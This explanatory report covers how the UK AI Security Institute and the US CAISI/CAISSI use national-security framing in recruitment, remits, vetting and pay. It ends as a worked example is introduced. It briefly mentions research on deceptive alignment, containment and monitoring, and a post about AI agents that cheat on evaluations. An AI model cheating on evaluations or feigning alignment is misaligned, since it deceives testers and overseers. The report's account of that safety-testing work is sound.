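# National-security framing in UK and US AI safety institute recruitment, and its critics

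## The two institutes and their changes of name and remit

The British and American governments each run a public body that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. Both bodies started in 2023 as an "AI Safety Institute" and have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British one (UK AISI for short, under either name) became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one (the US centre) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Commerce Department, and has been renamed twice since June 2025.

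Both institutes recruit partly by offering work with the national security community and access to knowledge held only inside government. Critics object that this kind of framing has made AI safety a security matter, with officials presenting AI risk chiefly as a question of protecting the state and the public from weapons, cyberattack and hostile powers. The institutes' work shifted toward security more gradually than their new names suggest, and both were already doing security work while they still had "safety" in their names.

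| Date | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce, later the Frontier AI Taskforce | |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute | |
| June 2025 | | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| September 2026 | | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

### What the institutes do

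Staff at both bodies test models, study the safeguards meant to stop models from helping with harmful requests, and advise the rest of government on their findings. The AI Security Institute says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and that it also develops and tests mitigations. The OECD's database entry, *AI Security Institute* (2026), lists evaluations of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with testing tools, published methods, and research on misuse and on deceptive alignment (a model appearing to share its developers' aims while pursuing others). The US centre does similar testing and also helps industry write voluntary standards.

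Much of this depends on pre-release access, which is permission that AI companies voluntarily give to test a model before the public can use it. The US body announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that by then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Under the new agreements, developers may provide versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This matters because an evaluator can learn little about a model's knowledge of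 nerve agents if the model refuses to discuss them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 voluntary access agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the testing. It also says that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The testers therefore rely on voluntary access, but the US government has stronger powers it can choose to use.

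The tests cover two broad kinds of danger. Misuse risk is harm done by people using AI, for example to build a weapon or break into computers. Loss of control is harm that arises when people can no longer oversee, correct or shut down an AI system. Misuse involves a human adversary, so it is familiar to police, intelligence and defence agencies. Loss of control need not involve anyone with bad intentions, and spy agencies have no obvious experience with it. The tests overlap somewhat, since a model that can break into computers on its own is worrying on both counts, but a remit that covers only misuse would leave out much of what AI safety researchers have worried about.

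### The UK: from taskforce to AI Security Institute

UK AISI grew out of a small government team, the Foundation Model Taskforce, which began work in April 2023 and soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce. After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, described it as the first state-backed body devoted to the safety of advanced AI. Its mission was to minimise surprise to "the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in the technology. That wording is much broader than national security, though it does not exclude it.

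Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after an international AI summit in Paris. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, tied the name to "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Officials also wrote that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", a statement that anyone arguing about the renaming has to address.

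Yet Kyle also said in the release that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said that the focus had been on security from the start. These claims are consistent with the exclusion of bias only if bias was already a small part of the institute's work. It may well have been, but both men had an interest in presenting the change as continuity.

Ten days later Kyle set out the details in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science and technology committee. In it Kyle (2025) described several things as new:

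- The institute had a criminal misuse team, which would work directly with the Home Office on crime and security research. The February release gave AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as one area of focus.
- Kyle had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".
- Bias and freedom of speech were to be the business of other parts of his department, through a grant programme on fairness and through work on AI assurance (methods for checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly).

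He justified the change partly by saying that it brought the institute into line with what the public expected of such a body, but he offered no evidence for this.

It is less clear whether the partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, was new. In the release of 14 February, officials wrote that the institute "will" partner with the laboratory to assess risks from frontier AI. In the letter, however, Kyle wrote that the institute's scientists "collaborate closely" with the laboratory on the dual-use abilities of advanced AI, meaning those with both civilian and military applications. He introduced the passage by saying that the institute would continue to work closely with partners across government. Most likely, the collaboration already existed and the announcement gave it more prominence. Kyle also named the National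 Cyber Security Centre and the wider national security community as partners.

Kyle also wrote in the February 2025 letter of a clear upward trend over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities "most relevant to national security". That period began in August 2023, before the institute had replaced the taskforce. He did not say who had measured the trend, but somebody must have been looking at those capabilities well before the change of name for him to report it.

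Kyle also kept loss of control within the institute's remit when he took "safety" out of its name. He closed his letter by citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks will come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. The government told the Commons much the same that day in a written statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), which added that the institute would be critical to the work. These statements are a weaker commitment than a named team or a budget would be.

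Accounts differ on whether the remit grew or shrank. The OECD's database entry describes the renaming as a broadening that brought in AI-enabled cyber threats and adversarial uses of AI. Kyle's letter reads more like a narrowing of emphasis with one new team added, and as the minister's own account, it is better evidence on this point than a database summary.

The official wording has continued to change since. According to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), the institute published a research agenda in May 2025 on what it called the hardest technical challenges in AI security, and refined its mission to building evidence that helps policymakers keep the country safe. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre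 of government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* gives faster adoption of AI across the public sector, not security, as the reason. The mission statement now on the institute's government page mentions neither national security nor crime.

### The US: from AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The American institute grew out of a policy that treated national security as one concern among many. In October 2023 President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Its opening section lists the possible harms of AI as fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weakened competition and, last, risks to national security. The US AI Safety Institute followed within days, inside NIST.

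Within a year the institute had explicit national security tasks, under a Democratic president and while "safety" was still in its name. National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which Biden signed in October 2024, made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing before and after release. Its tasks under the memorandum included testing frontier models for abilities that could threaten national security, including help with offensive cyber operations and with biological or chemical weapons. In November 2024 the institute set up and chaired a taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), with members from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others.

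President Trump rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He replaced NSM-25 with his own memorandum in June 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) dismissed the old memorandum as a source of "ideological mandates".

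The institute's first change of name came in June 2025, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST, and in slides for an advisory committee NIST (2025) described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and collaborative research. That is close to the role NSM-25 had given the old institute. In a statement published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also spoke of the same core mission continuing under a new name.

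The current name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super Intelligence" (SI) is the administration's new term for AI in general. The agency sets out the centre's tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISSI is to:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry with voluntary standards;
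- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may pose risks to national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition;
- look for security weaknesses and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave);
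- coordinate with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the Intelligence Community;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and work for US dominance of international standards.

The second and fifth tasks continue what the institute was doing in 2024. The emphasis on adversaries and foreign regulation most clearly reflects the Trump administration's priorities. The centre has already acted on the emphasis on adversaries by assessing GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Loss of control is not on the list, though the centre has done some related work, including a post on its research blog about AI agents that cheat on evaluations. Misuse testing also remains prominent. In November 2026 the centre asked for public comment on draft guidance,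 announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability that a person gains from using a model.

The US centre's second task covers only unclassified work, which distinguishes it from a branch of the intelligence services. Trump assigned the classified work to other agencies on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out reading this as a compulsory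 licence. NIST has a consultative role. The Congressional Research Service sees in the order an apparent shift of federal attention from AI safety to AI security. If so, much of the new security work has gone to agencies other than the US centre.

### The "Super Intelligence" order and the Clayton task force

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that American documents would use "super" in place of "artificial". A week later he signed an executive order committing the executive branch to the new term "to the maximum extent permitted by law" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*).

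The order changed little beyond vocabulary. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), "Super Intelligence" covers whatever US law already defines as AI, and existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a fuller definition for Congress. AI researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so the US centre's new name can mislead, because its work covers ordinary commercial models. NIST describes the centre's main role as it did in June 2025, except that "SI" replaces "AI".

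On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. The group is to coordinate federal work on AI and consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to the Associated Press report *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026). Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

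The US centre, CAISSI, remains part of NIST and so of the Commerce Department, although an intelligence chief now heads AI policy. The announcement, as the Associated Press reported it, gave the Force no stated authority over the centre. Clayton's new brief also extends well beyond intelligence, into what *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) called broad domestic technology and economic policy. The Force may still influence the centre's work informally, for instance through Bessent, whose department helps lead the testing framework on which NIST is consulted.

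## What the job adverts offer and require

Recruiters at the two institutes use "national security" in three senses that a candidate could easily confuse. It can mean that staff work with people from intelligence, defence or the police. It can mean that they have access to knowledge held only inside government, some of it secret. It can also mean that they study threats to the state and the public. An institute can offer any of these without the others. For example, a researcher on loss of control might work with a former intelligence officer without seeing a secret document or studying a hostile state.

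### National security in the UK pitch since 2023

The British recruitment pitch featured national security officials from the start. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report, which also appealed for applicants. The report began with a new seven-member advisory board that included three security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The board also included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. The Taskforce explained that some risks from frontier systems "touch areas of national security". It also praised its new director for his "General Groves" energy, a reference to the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project.

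The Taskforce offered applicants a chance to build the state's ability to assess AI, colleagues from places such as DeepMind, and the same resources they would have at the leading companies. The board gave the team standing, but the Taskforce did not tell applicants that they would learn what the board's members knew.

The AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, listed ten roles in January 2024 without using the phrase "national security". It copied most of the list's introduction word for word from its founding paper of November 2023, but left out a sentence in which the UK government had written that only governments can run evaluations on national security issues, because these need "access to very sensitive knowledge". It also cut the preceding sentence, on the uneven quality of companies' own safety research, so it may just have been shortening the text. Some of the jobs still dealt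 with security threats, including one leading tests of how far AI could help with cyberattacks.

After the change of name, the adverts were more explicit about the subject of the work. In an advert from spring 2025, the AI Security Institute told applicants that it focused on "risks with security implications", a phrase from the press release on the renaming, which it said included loss of control. By early 2026 it had dropped that passage. The standard introduction now describes the institute as the world's largest and best-funded team working on advanced AI risks, with "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office.

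For a while, the AI Security Institute's leadership also suggested a focus on national security. In June 2026 the list of leaders on its *About* page began with Adam Beaumont, the interim director, and the only credential it gave for him was his former post as GCHQ's chief AI officer. His official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, also lists crisis leadership during major terrorist incidents. His appointment in 2025 "appears to cement AISI's focus on national security", according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. That was a journalist's inference, but a reasonable one.

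The order of names is weak evidence, since Beaumont was running the institute and directors usually come first. The rest of the page is more mixed. The institute said its advisory board consisted of national security and machine learning leaders, but it named only one member, Bengio. Of its seven example research areas, the first two were cyber misuse and safeguards against misuse, and the other five were alignment (whether AI systems behave as their developers intend), control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience.

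Beaumont has since gone back to GCHQ. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and long-standing government adviser on AI, became director in August 2026, and that Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. Burnikell had already been head of safety in the original taskforce and later deputy director of the institute's research unit, according to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, although UKTN presented both men as newcomers. When the institute published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on 30 November, it called both men its directors. Published accounts of their careers focus on technology policy and the civil service, so someone applying now would no longer be joining an institute led by a former intelligence official.

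### The standard UK benefits

Most of what the UK's AI Security Institute offers recruits has little to do with national security. On 23 November 2026 its *Careers* page listed 17 benefits, and its individual adverts include nearly the same list. Only one of the 17 mentions national security, as one of four fields whose experts recruits would work with: "Work with experts across national security, policy, AI research and adjacent sciences."

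The other professional benefits include pre-release access to several frontier models, ample computing power, freedom from product pressure, opportunities to publish, and work with leading AI companies. The rest are ordinary terms of employment, such as leave and pensions. The exclusive access that the institute lists as standard is therefore to companies' unreleased models, not to state secrets.

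The institute still offers work with "the Prime Minister's AI Advisor", but this may be out of date. Jade Leung held that post while she was also the institute's chief technology officer. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government said that it would appoint a new adviser in due course. The offer was easy to honour while the adviser worked at the institute, but her successor may not have the same connection to it.

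### The Agentic AI Risk Modelling advert

One advert from early 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, goes well beyond the standard list. The institute sought researchers at every level from junior to principal for a new team on AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The team would work out in detail how agents could cause harm and what could prevent it, focusing on measures that the British government is well placed to carry out. A repost on a jobs site, the AI Security Institute's *Research scientist*, gives the advert's date as 12 January, and applications closed on 8 March.

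The work mainly concerns loss of control. The institute's sample projects included detailed models of deceptive alignment in a system that a company is using internally, and of a long cyberattack by an AI agent. The institute wrote that risk models for agents were far less developed than those for cybersecurity or for chemical and biological risks. It said the new team would close the gap by drawing on "expertise only available within government", especially in the national security community, and that the resulting work would be "far more developed" than anything in academia or industry.

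This is the clearest British offer of knowledge that an outsider cannot get, but it is vague. "Expertise" could equally mean classified reports or the judgement of people who have spent their careers defending networks or anticipating sabotage. The institute gave no example of a fact or method that only government has.

The phrase "national security" occurs five times in the advert, which helps to narrow down what the institute meant:

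- Four of the five refer to people whom the recruit would work with or consult. They are the community with the special expertise, the "stakeholders" who give input on mitigations, the stakeholders who help to put measures into practice, and the experts in the standard benefits list.
- The fifth comes in the selection criteria, as one of several fields in which an applicant might have produced threat models.

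The institute offered AI safety researchers work on a problem they already cared about, with colleagues from the security world and access to knowledge through them. None of the five adverts presents hostile states as the topic of the work.

Those colleagues would probably be most useful on mitigations. The institute's examples included monitoring infrastructure, containment protocols and compute governance (controls on the computing power that AI needs). People who protect government networks presumably know a lot about monitoring and containment, and the state can act on their advice in ways that a university cannot. Intelligence files seem less likely to add much to a model of deceptive alignment, which largely depends on how training shapes an AI system.

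The institute wanted people deeply familiar with cybersecurity or with research on AI alignment and safety, so it did not ask for a security background here either. The team was still looking for a leader on 12 October 2026, when the AI Security Institute's vacancy board had eight listings. The institute listed that post under "Alignment", separately from the cyber and chem-bio teams.

No explicit promise of "sensitive" or "classified" information appears in this advert, the three other British adverts from 2026 discussed below, or the careers page. The closest official wording is "very sensitive knowledge" in the 2023 founding paper, which is a policy document. Candidates can still infer from the institute's vetting requirements that some posts involve secrets.

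### UK vetting, residency and nationality

Everyone who joins UK AISI must pass a criminal record check and the baseline personnel security standard, the civil service's basic pre-employment check. National security vetting goes further and has three levels. The Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) is the lightest. Security Check (SC) normally allows regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting (DV), the most intrusive, allows regular access to top secret material.

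The AI Security Institute says on its careers page that not all roles need vetting, but its adverts state a strong preference for people eligible for Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) clearance. Requirements above that depend on the team, and the chem-bio team's are the strictest. The team's *Expression of Interest*, a standing page where people can register without a specific vacancy, makes Developed Vetting (DV) a condition of appointment. *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* requires only Security Check (SC) clearance, with DV as a possibility, but the post is open only to UK nationals. The *Expression of Interest* for the Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team mentions work with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, yet it states only the usual preference for CTC.

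| UK page (2026) | Vetting | UK residency | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careers page | Varies; some roles need none | CTC and SC: 2 years or more; DV: 10 years or more | Almost any for technical roles |
| Agentic AI Risk Modelling | SC eligibility preferred; DV possible | SC: last 2 years; DV: about 5 years | Any may apply |
| Cyber and Autonomous Systems, expression of interest | CTC eligibility preferred | Not stated | Any may apply |
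| Chem-bio, expression of interest | DV required | DV: 5 of the last 10 years, including 12 months in a row | Any may apply |
| Chem-bio software engineer | SC required; DV possible | SC: past 5 years; DV: about 10 years | UK nationals only |

The institute's pages give different residency requirements for the same clearance. For DV, two pages give about five years and two give about ten. On 23 November 2026, the chem-bio expression of interest gave the lower figure and the careers page gave the higher one. Part of that difference may arise because the chem-bio page states the minimum, while the careers page states what DV "usually" requires. That doesn't explain the difference between the two job adverts, which both state what DV "typically" needs but give around five years in one and around ten in the other. The figure for SC also varies, at either two years or five. Someone who has lived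 in London for six years would need to ask the institute whether they met the requirement for a given post.

The institute's nationality rules are looser for technical roles than for non-technical ones. For technical roles, the institute says it can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor visas. For non-technical roles, it applies the civil service rules, which require Commonwealth citizenship, settled status or something similar. The chem-bio engineering post is an exception. Its advert restricts applications to UK nationals but then includes the institute's usual paragraph encouraging applicants of any nationality. The specific restriction presumably overrides the general text.

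Applicants for the chem-bio posts do not need security clearance when they apply. The institute sponsors the candidates it selects through the clearance process and makes the job conditional on the result.

### The US notices

The American centre is more direct about the security work its jobs involve, at least for some teams. It advertised on USAJobs, the federal jobs site, under its earlier name, CAISI.

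In its 2026 notice for cyber experts, CAISI combined all three senses of national security. The recruit would work with the US national security community, test how well AI models can attack computer systems, and use secret intelligence to do so. "Position duties require immediate access to classified intelligence," the centre wrote, so applicants must already hold a TS/SCI clearance. This covers top secret material and sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence that agencies restrict further, to people they have approved for a particular programme. The centre also asked for a year's experience in offensive cyber work, such as developing exploits. The recruit's results would inform "federal defensive and offensive cyber strategies".

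The centre uses the word "classified", which the British adverts do not use, to describe a condition of the job rather than a benefit.

Two CAISI adverts for biology posts differ on security clearance, so the topic alone does not determine the requirement. One sought someone to run "national security-related evaluations" of specialised biological models, such as those that help to design molecules, and stated no clearance requirement. The other, *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations*, which a jobs site published on 1 May 2026, required a current TS/SCI clearance. The lead would coordinate with other agencies and represent the centre in their working groups, which may explain the difference.

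Although the body's official task is to lead unclassified evaluations, it needs staff with access to classified intelligence, most likely because testers have to know what real attackers are attempting before they can design a realistic test.

For its Frontier Assessment team, CAISI wanted someone to "track strategic competition and threats to national security". The duties include evaluating foreign AI systems and helping other teams assess cyber, biological and chemical risks. Much, if not all, of the job concerns national security, but applicants need experience in machine learning or software engineering, and the notice does not require a security clearance. The centre accepted applications for just under three weeks in February 2026, according to a copy of the notice, CAISI's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026).

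Other jobs at the centre have no obvious security content. CAISI advertised for a scientist on the Applied Systems team to study how AI performs in businesses and federal agencies, and for a social scientist on the Partnerships team to manage relations with AI companies and deliver technical guidelines. Neither notice uses the phrase "national security". The other four of these six notices refer to national security in describing the work, and two of them require a TS/SCI clearance.

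The centre's general appeals are broader in tone. In a call for interest in December 2025, CAISI described itself as a startup within government, as UK AISI does, and invited engineers, scientists and anyone else "with a passion for AI". It mentioned close partnerships across government, "including the intelligence community". On its current careers page, updated on 30 September 2026, the centre refers instead to "the national security community", a wider group. It also states that employment requires US citizenship and in-person work in Washington or San Francisco, though some other forms of engagement may allow different arrangements.

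The two countries' requirements differ most for cyber work. The British team tests frontier models for hacking ability before release, and foreigners without clearance can apply through its standing page. The American post involves much the same testing but is open only to people who already hold one of the highest US clearances. People normally get such a clearance only through a job in government or with a contractor, so the requirement favours those already working in security. The comparison is slightly unfair because the British page does not describe a specific post, and the institute says it will state any higher requirement in the advert for a particular role.

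Neither body was hiring many people in late 2026. On 23 November, UK AISI listed no open technical roles and one non-technical post, for a workplace technology engineer, although both expressions of interest remained online. The American centre's careers page described six teams, all marked "not hiring at this time". Its Applied Systems team takes part in a National Academies research fellowship scheme, which has application rounds in February and August.

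| | UK AISI | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| On offer | Pre-release access to models, computing power, links to No. 10, chances to publish; security experts as colleagues | Testing with leading AI companies; partnerships across government, including the national security community |
| Vetting | Basic check for all; CTC eligibility preferred; SC or DV for some posts | Current TS/SCI clearance for some cyber and chem-bio posts; none stated for others |
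| Nationality | Almost any for technical roles; UK nationals only for at least one chem-bio post | US citizens only |
| Subject of work | Cyber and chem-bio misuse, loss of control, alignment, human influence | Cyber and chem-bio capabilities, foreign AI and competition, security of AI agents, measurement |

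## Why the offer attracts some candidates and deters others

An AI safety researcher might join one of the institutes for three reasons. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network requires information that only governments hold. The institutes' findings reach officials who can act on them. And because a public body has no product to sell, its staff can report bad news about a model without hurting their employer's sales. Only the first reason concerns national security itself, since a public laboratory with no link to the intelligence agencies could also offer influence and independence.

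### Knowledge, influence and independence

Testers most plausibly need secret information when they assess weapons and cyberattack risks. To judge whether a model's help makes a difference, they have to know which steps in making a nerve agent defeat most amateurs, or how hostile states currently break into networks. Companies can hire chemists and security researchers, but they lack the state's intelligence reports. The American centre's TRAINS taskforce puts its testers in contact with people who have those reports, including NSA experts, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

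Even here, secrets may matter less than the pitch implies. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, gives the misuse of models for biological harm as an example of a risk where AI developers already agree on the details of the threat. The institute can therefore concentrate on breaking the companies' defences, which takes skill at attacking models more than secret intelligence. He also describes wide disagreement about how plausible loss of control is, which intelligence files seem unlikely to settle.

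Christina Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, gave a different reason for government to do this research. In a podcast interview, *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), she pointed mainly to money and computing power, which many independent researchers lack.

The claim about influence holds up much better in Britain than in the United States. Irving wrote that he was helping to word the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made at a 2024 summit, within days of arriving. He also said that senior decision makers wanted to understand AI and that much of the institute's influence was out of public view, so outsiders cannot check it. There is also some public evidence. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government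 body outside the US with access for safety testing. It released findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times. However, the institute has no regulatory power.

The American centre tested an Anthropic model days before the government forced the model offline in 2026, but the results seem to have had little effect on the decision, which White House advisers and cabinet members fought over among themselves, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Officials at the centre have since been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Some think this could give the centre more prominence, while critics fear it could lead to altered or muted findings.

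UK AISI is only partly independent of AI companies. Its staff cannot have significant conflicts of interest, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. But the institute relies on companies' goodwill for access to models before release, which gives it some reason not to antagonise them. Governments can also interrupt this access. In September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). This weakens the offer for researchers who join mainly to study unreleased models.

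### What staff give as their reasons

Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the institute in April 2024. He gives two main reasons for the move in *Why I joined AISI*: progress on technical safety was too slow compared with progress in AI, and too few people were working on coordination between companies, governments and society. He also felt uneasy about safety work inside AI companies, because it speeds up AI development as well as making AI safer. He does not mention national security, and when he praises the mix of colleagues, he lists people from the civil service, policy, machine learning, other sciences, diplomacy and law.

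His reflections on leaving, two years later, do not mention national security either. He wrote that some of the institute's work was good because it was done within government, and that "sometimes it is good because AISI is an independent research org". He also said he had underrated how much safety research people could do outside AI companies.

Joseph Bloom, who leads a research team at the institute, gave similar reasons when readers of a recruitment post asked him to justify it. In *Joseph Bloom's Shortform*, he argued that knowledgeable officials would matter greatly if governments decided to regulate AI, and that even if they didn't, the institute could push companies towards better practice by exposing weak safeguards. He also praised his team's habit of recording its predictions before running experiments. On independence, he argued that most senior staff could already get jobs at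 AI companies and so had little need to impress them, though he conceded that junior staff might need to.

There is less testimony from the American side. Knight said that the US institute's early mandate focused on national security and public safety, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the use of AI to develop more AI. She was describing the mandate, not her reasons for taking the job. The policy writer Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that most of the institute's staff were worried about catastrophic AI risks. If he was right, the institute drew on the AI safety community even though much of its work concerned national security.

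None of these accounts comes from someone with a security background, and such people might well give different reasons. The Star's article says that some of UK AISI's employees came from British intelligence agencies. It quotes Adam Beaumont, the former GCHQ official who was then interim director, naming AI's mimicry of human behaviour as a major fear, but it does not say why he took the job. Former intelligence officers are also less likely than academics to explain their career choices online.

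This evidence is thin and self-selected. Irving and Bloom were both recruiting when they wrote, and the institute published Irving's first post on its own website. Both come from AI safety research, so security work for its own sake was unlikely to attract them. Researchers who saw the security language and never applied have no reason to write a post about it.

### What a candidate gives up

The biggest drawback for many candidates is the pay. The UK AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* lists five pay levels for technical staff, from £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, £76,475 is base salary and £68,525 is a "technical allowance". The employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of base salary only, or about £22,000 a year at that level.

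The Star reported that many staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Even a $2 million package would be about ten times the institute's top technical salary. But the institute sets this pay outside the usual government framework for digital specialists, so someone already in the civil service might see it as a pay rise.

The government has known about this problem from the start. In 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce said the hardest part of building its team was persuading leading AI researchers to join. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," it wrote, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. It described that mission as holding AI companies accountable in the public interest. Some staff now call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", a military phrase, though it mostly conveys that they do not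 expect to stay.

Vetting is slow and intrusive. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), an Institute for Law & AI study of how the US government could bring in outside experts during a crisis, says a Secret clearance takes several months. Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence can take from six months to over a year. The study adds that the rules on drug use may disqualify or discourage people, especially from Silicon Valley, and that shares or options in AI companies can create conflicts of interest. Delays are common elsewhere in the US government too. In September 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Some of the US centre's posts require a current clearance, which rules out candidates who would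 have to wait for one.

Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at UK AISI, has made a similar complaint about Britain. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, he said that lengthy and restrictive clearance can stop experts without a long history of UK residence from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. The government may therefore hire a specialist who cannot attend the meetings where their advice is needed. Wallich also criticised rigid promotion structures, which are unrelated to security.

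Limits on publishing matter to researchers because published work helps them get their next job. UK AISI promises opportunities to publish but keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies. The American centre has restricted publication further. In June 2026 Trump administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) defended the centre's work in a letter that month, arguing that open findings benefit future researchers. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, although the centre released draft guidance for public comment the same month.

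American recruits also face a political risk. In February 2025 the administration targeted the US institute in its mass firings of probationary employees, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). In April 2026 the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned within months. Researchers at AI companies have some of the most relevant experience, but they could reasonably conclude that this experience might count against them.

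### A worked example

The table uses the example of a Brazilian alignment researcher who has lived in London for exactly two years on a work visa. UK AISI had few openings by late November 2026, so the table draws on the fuller 12 October list from the AI Security Institute's *Current openings*, along with its standing pages and general rules.

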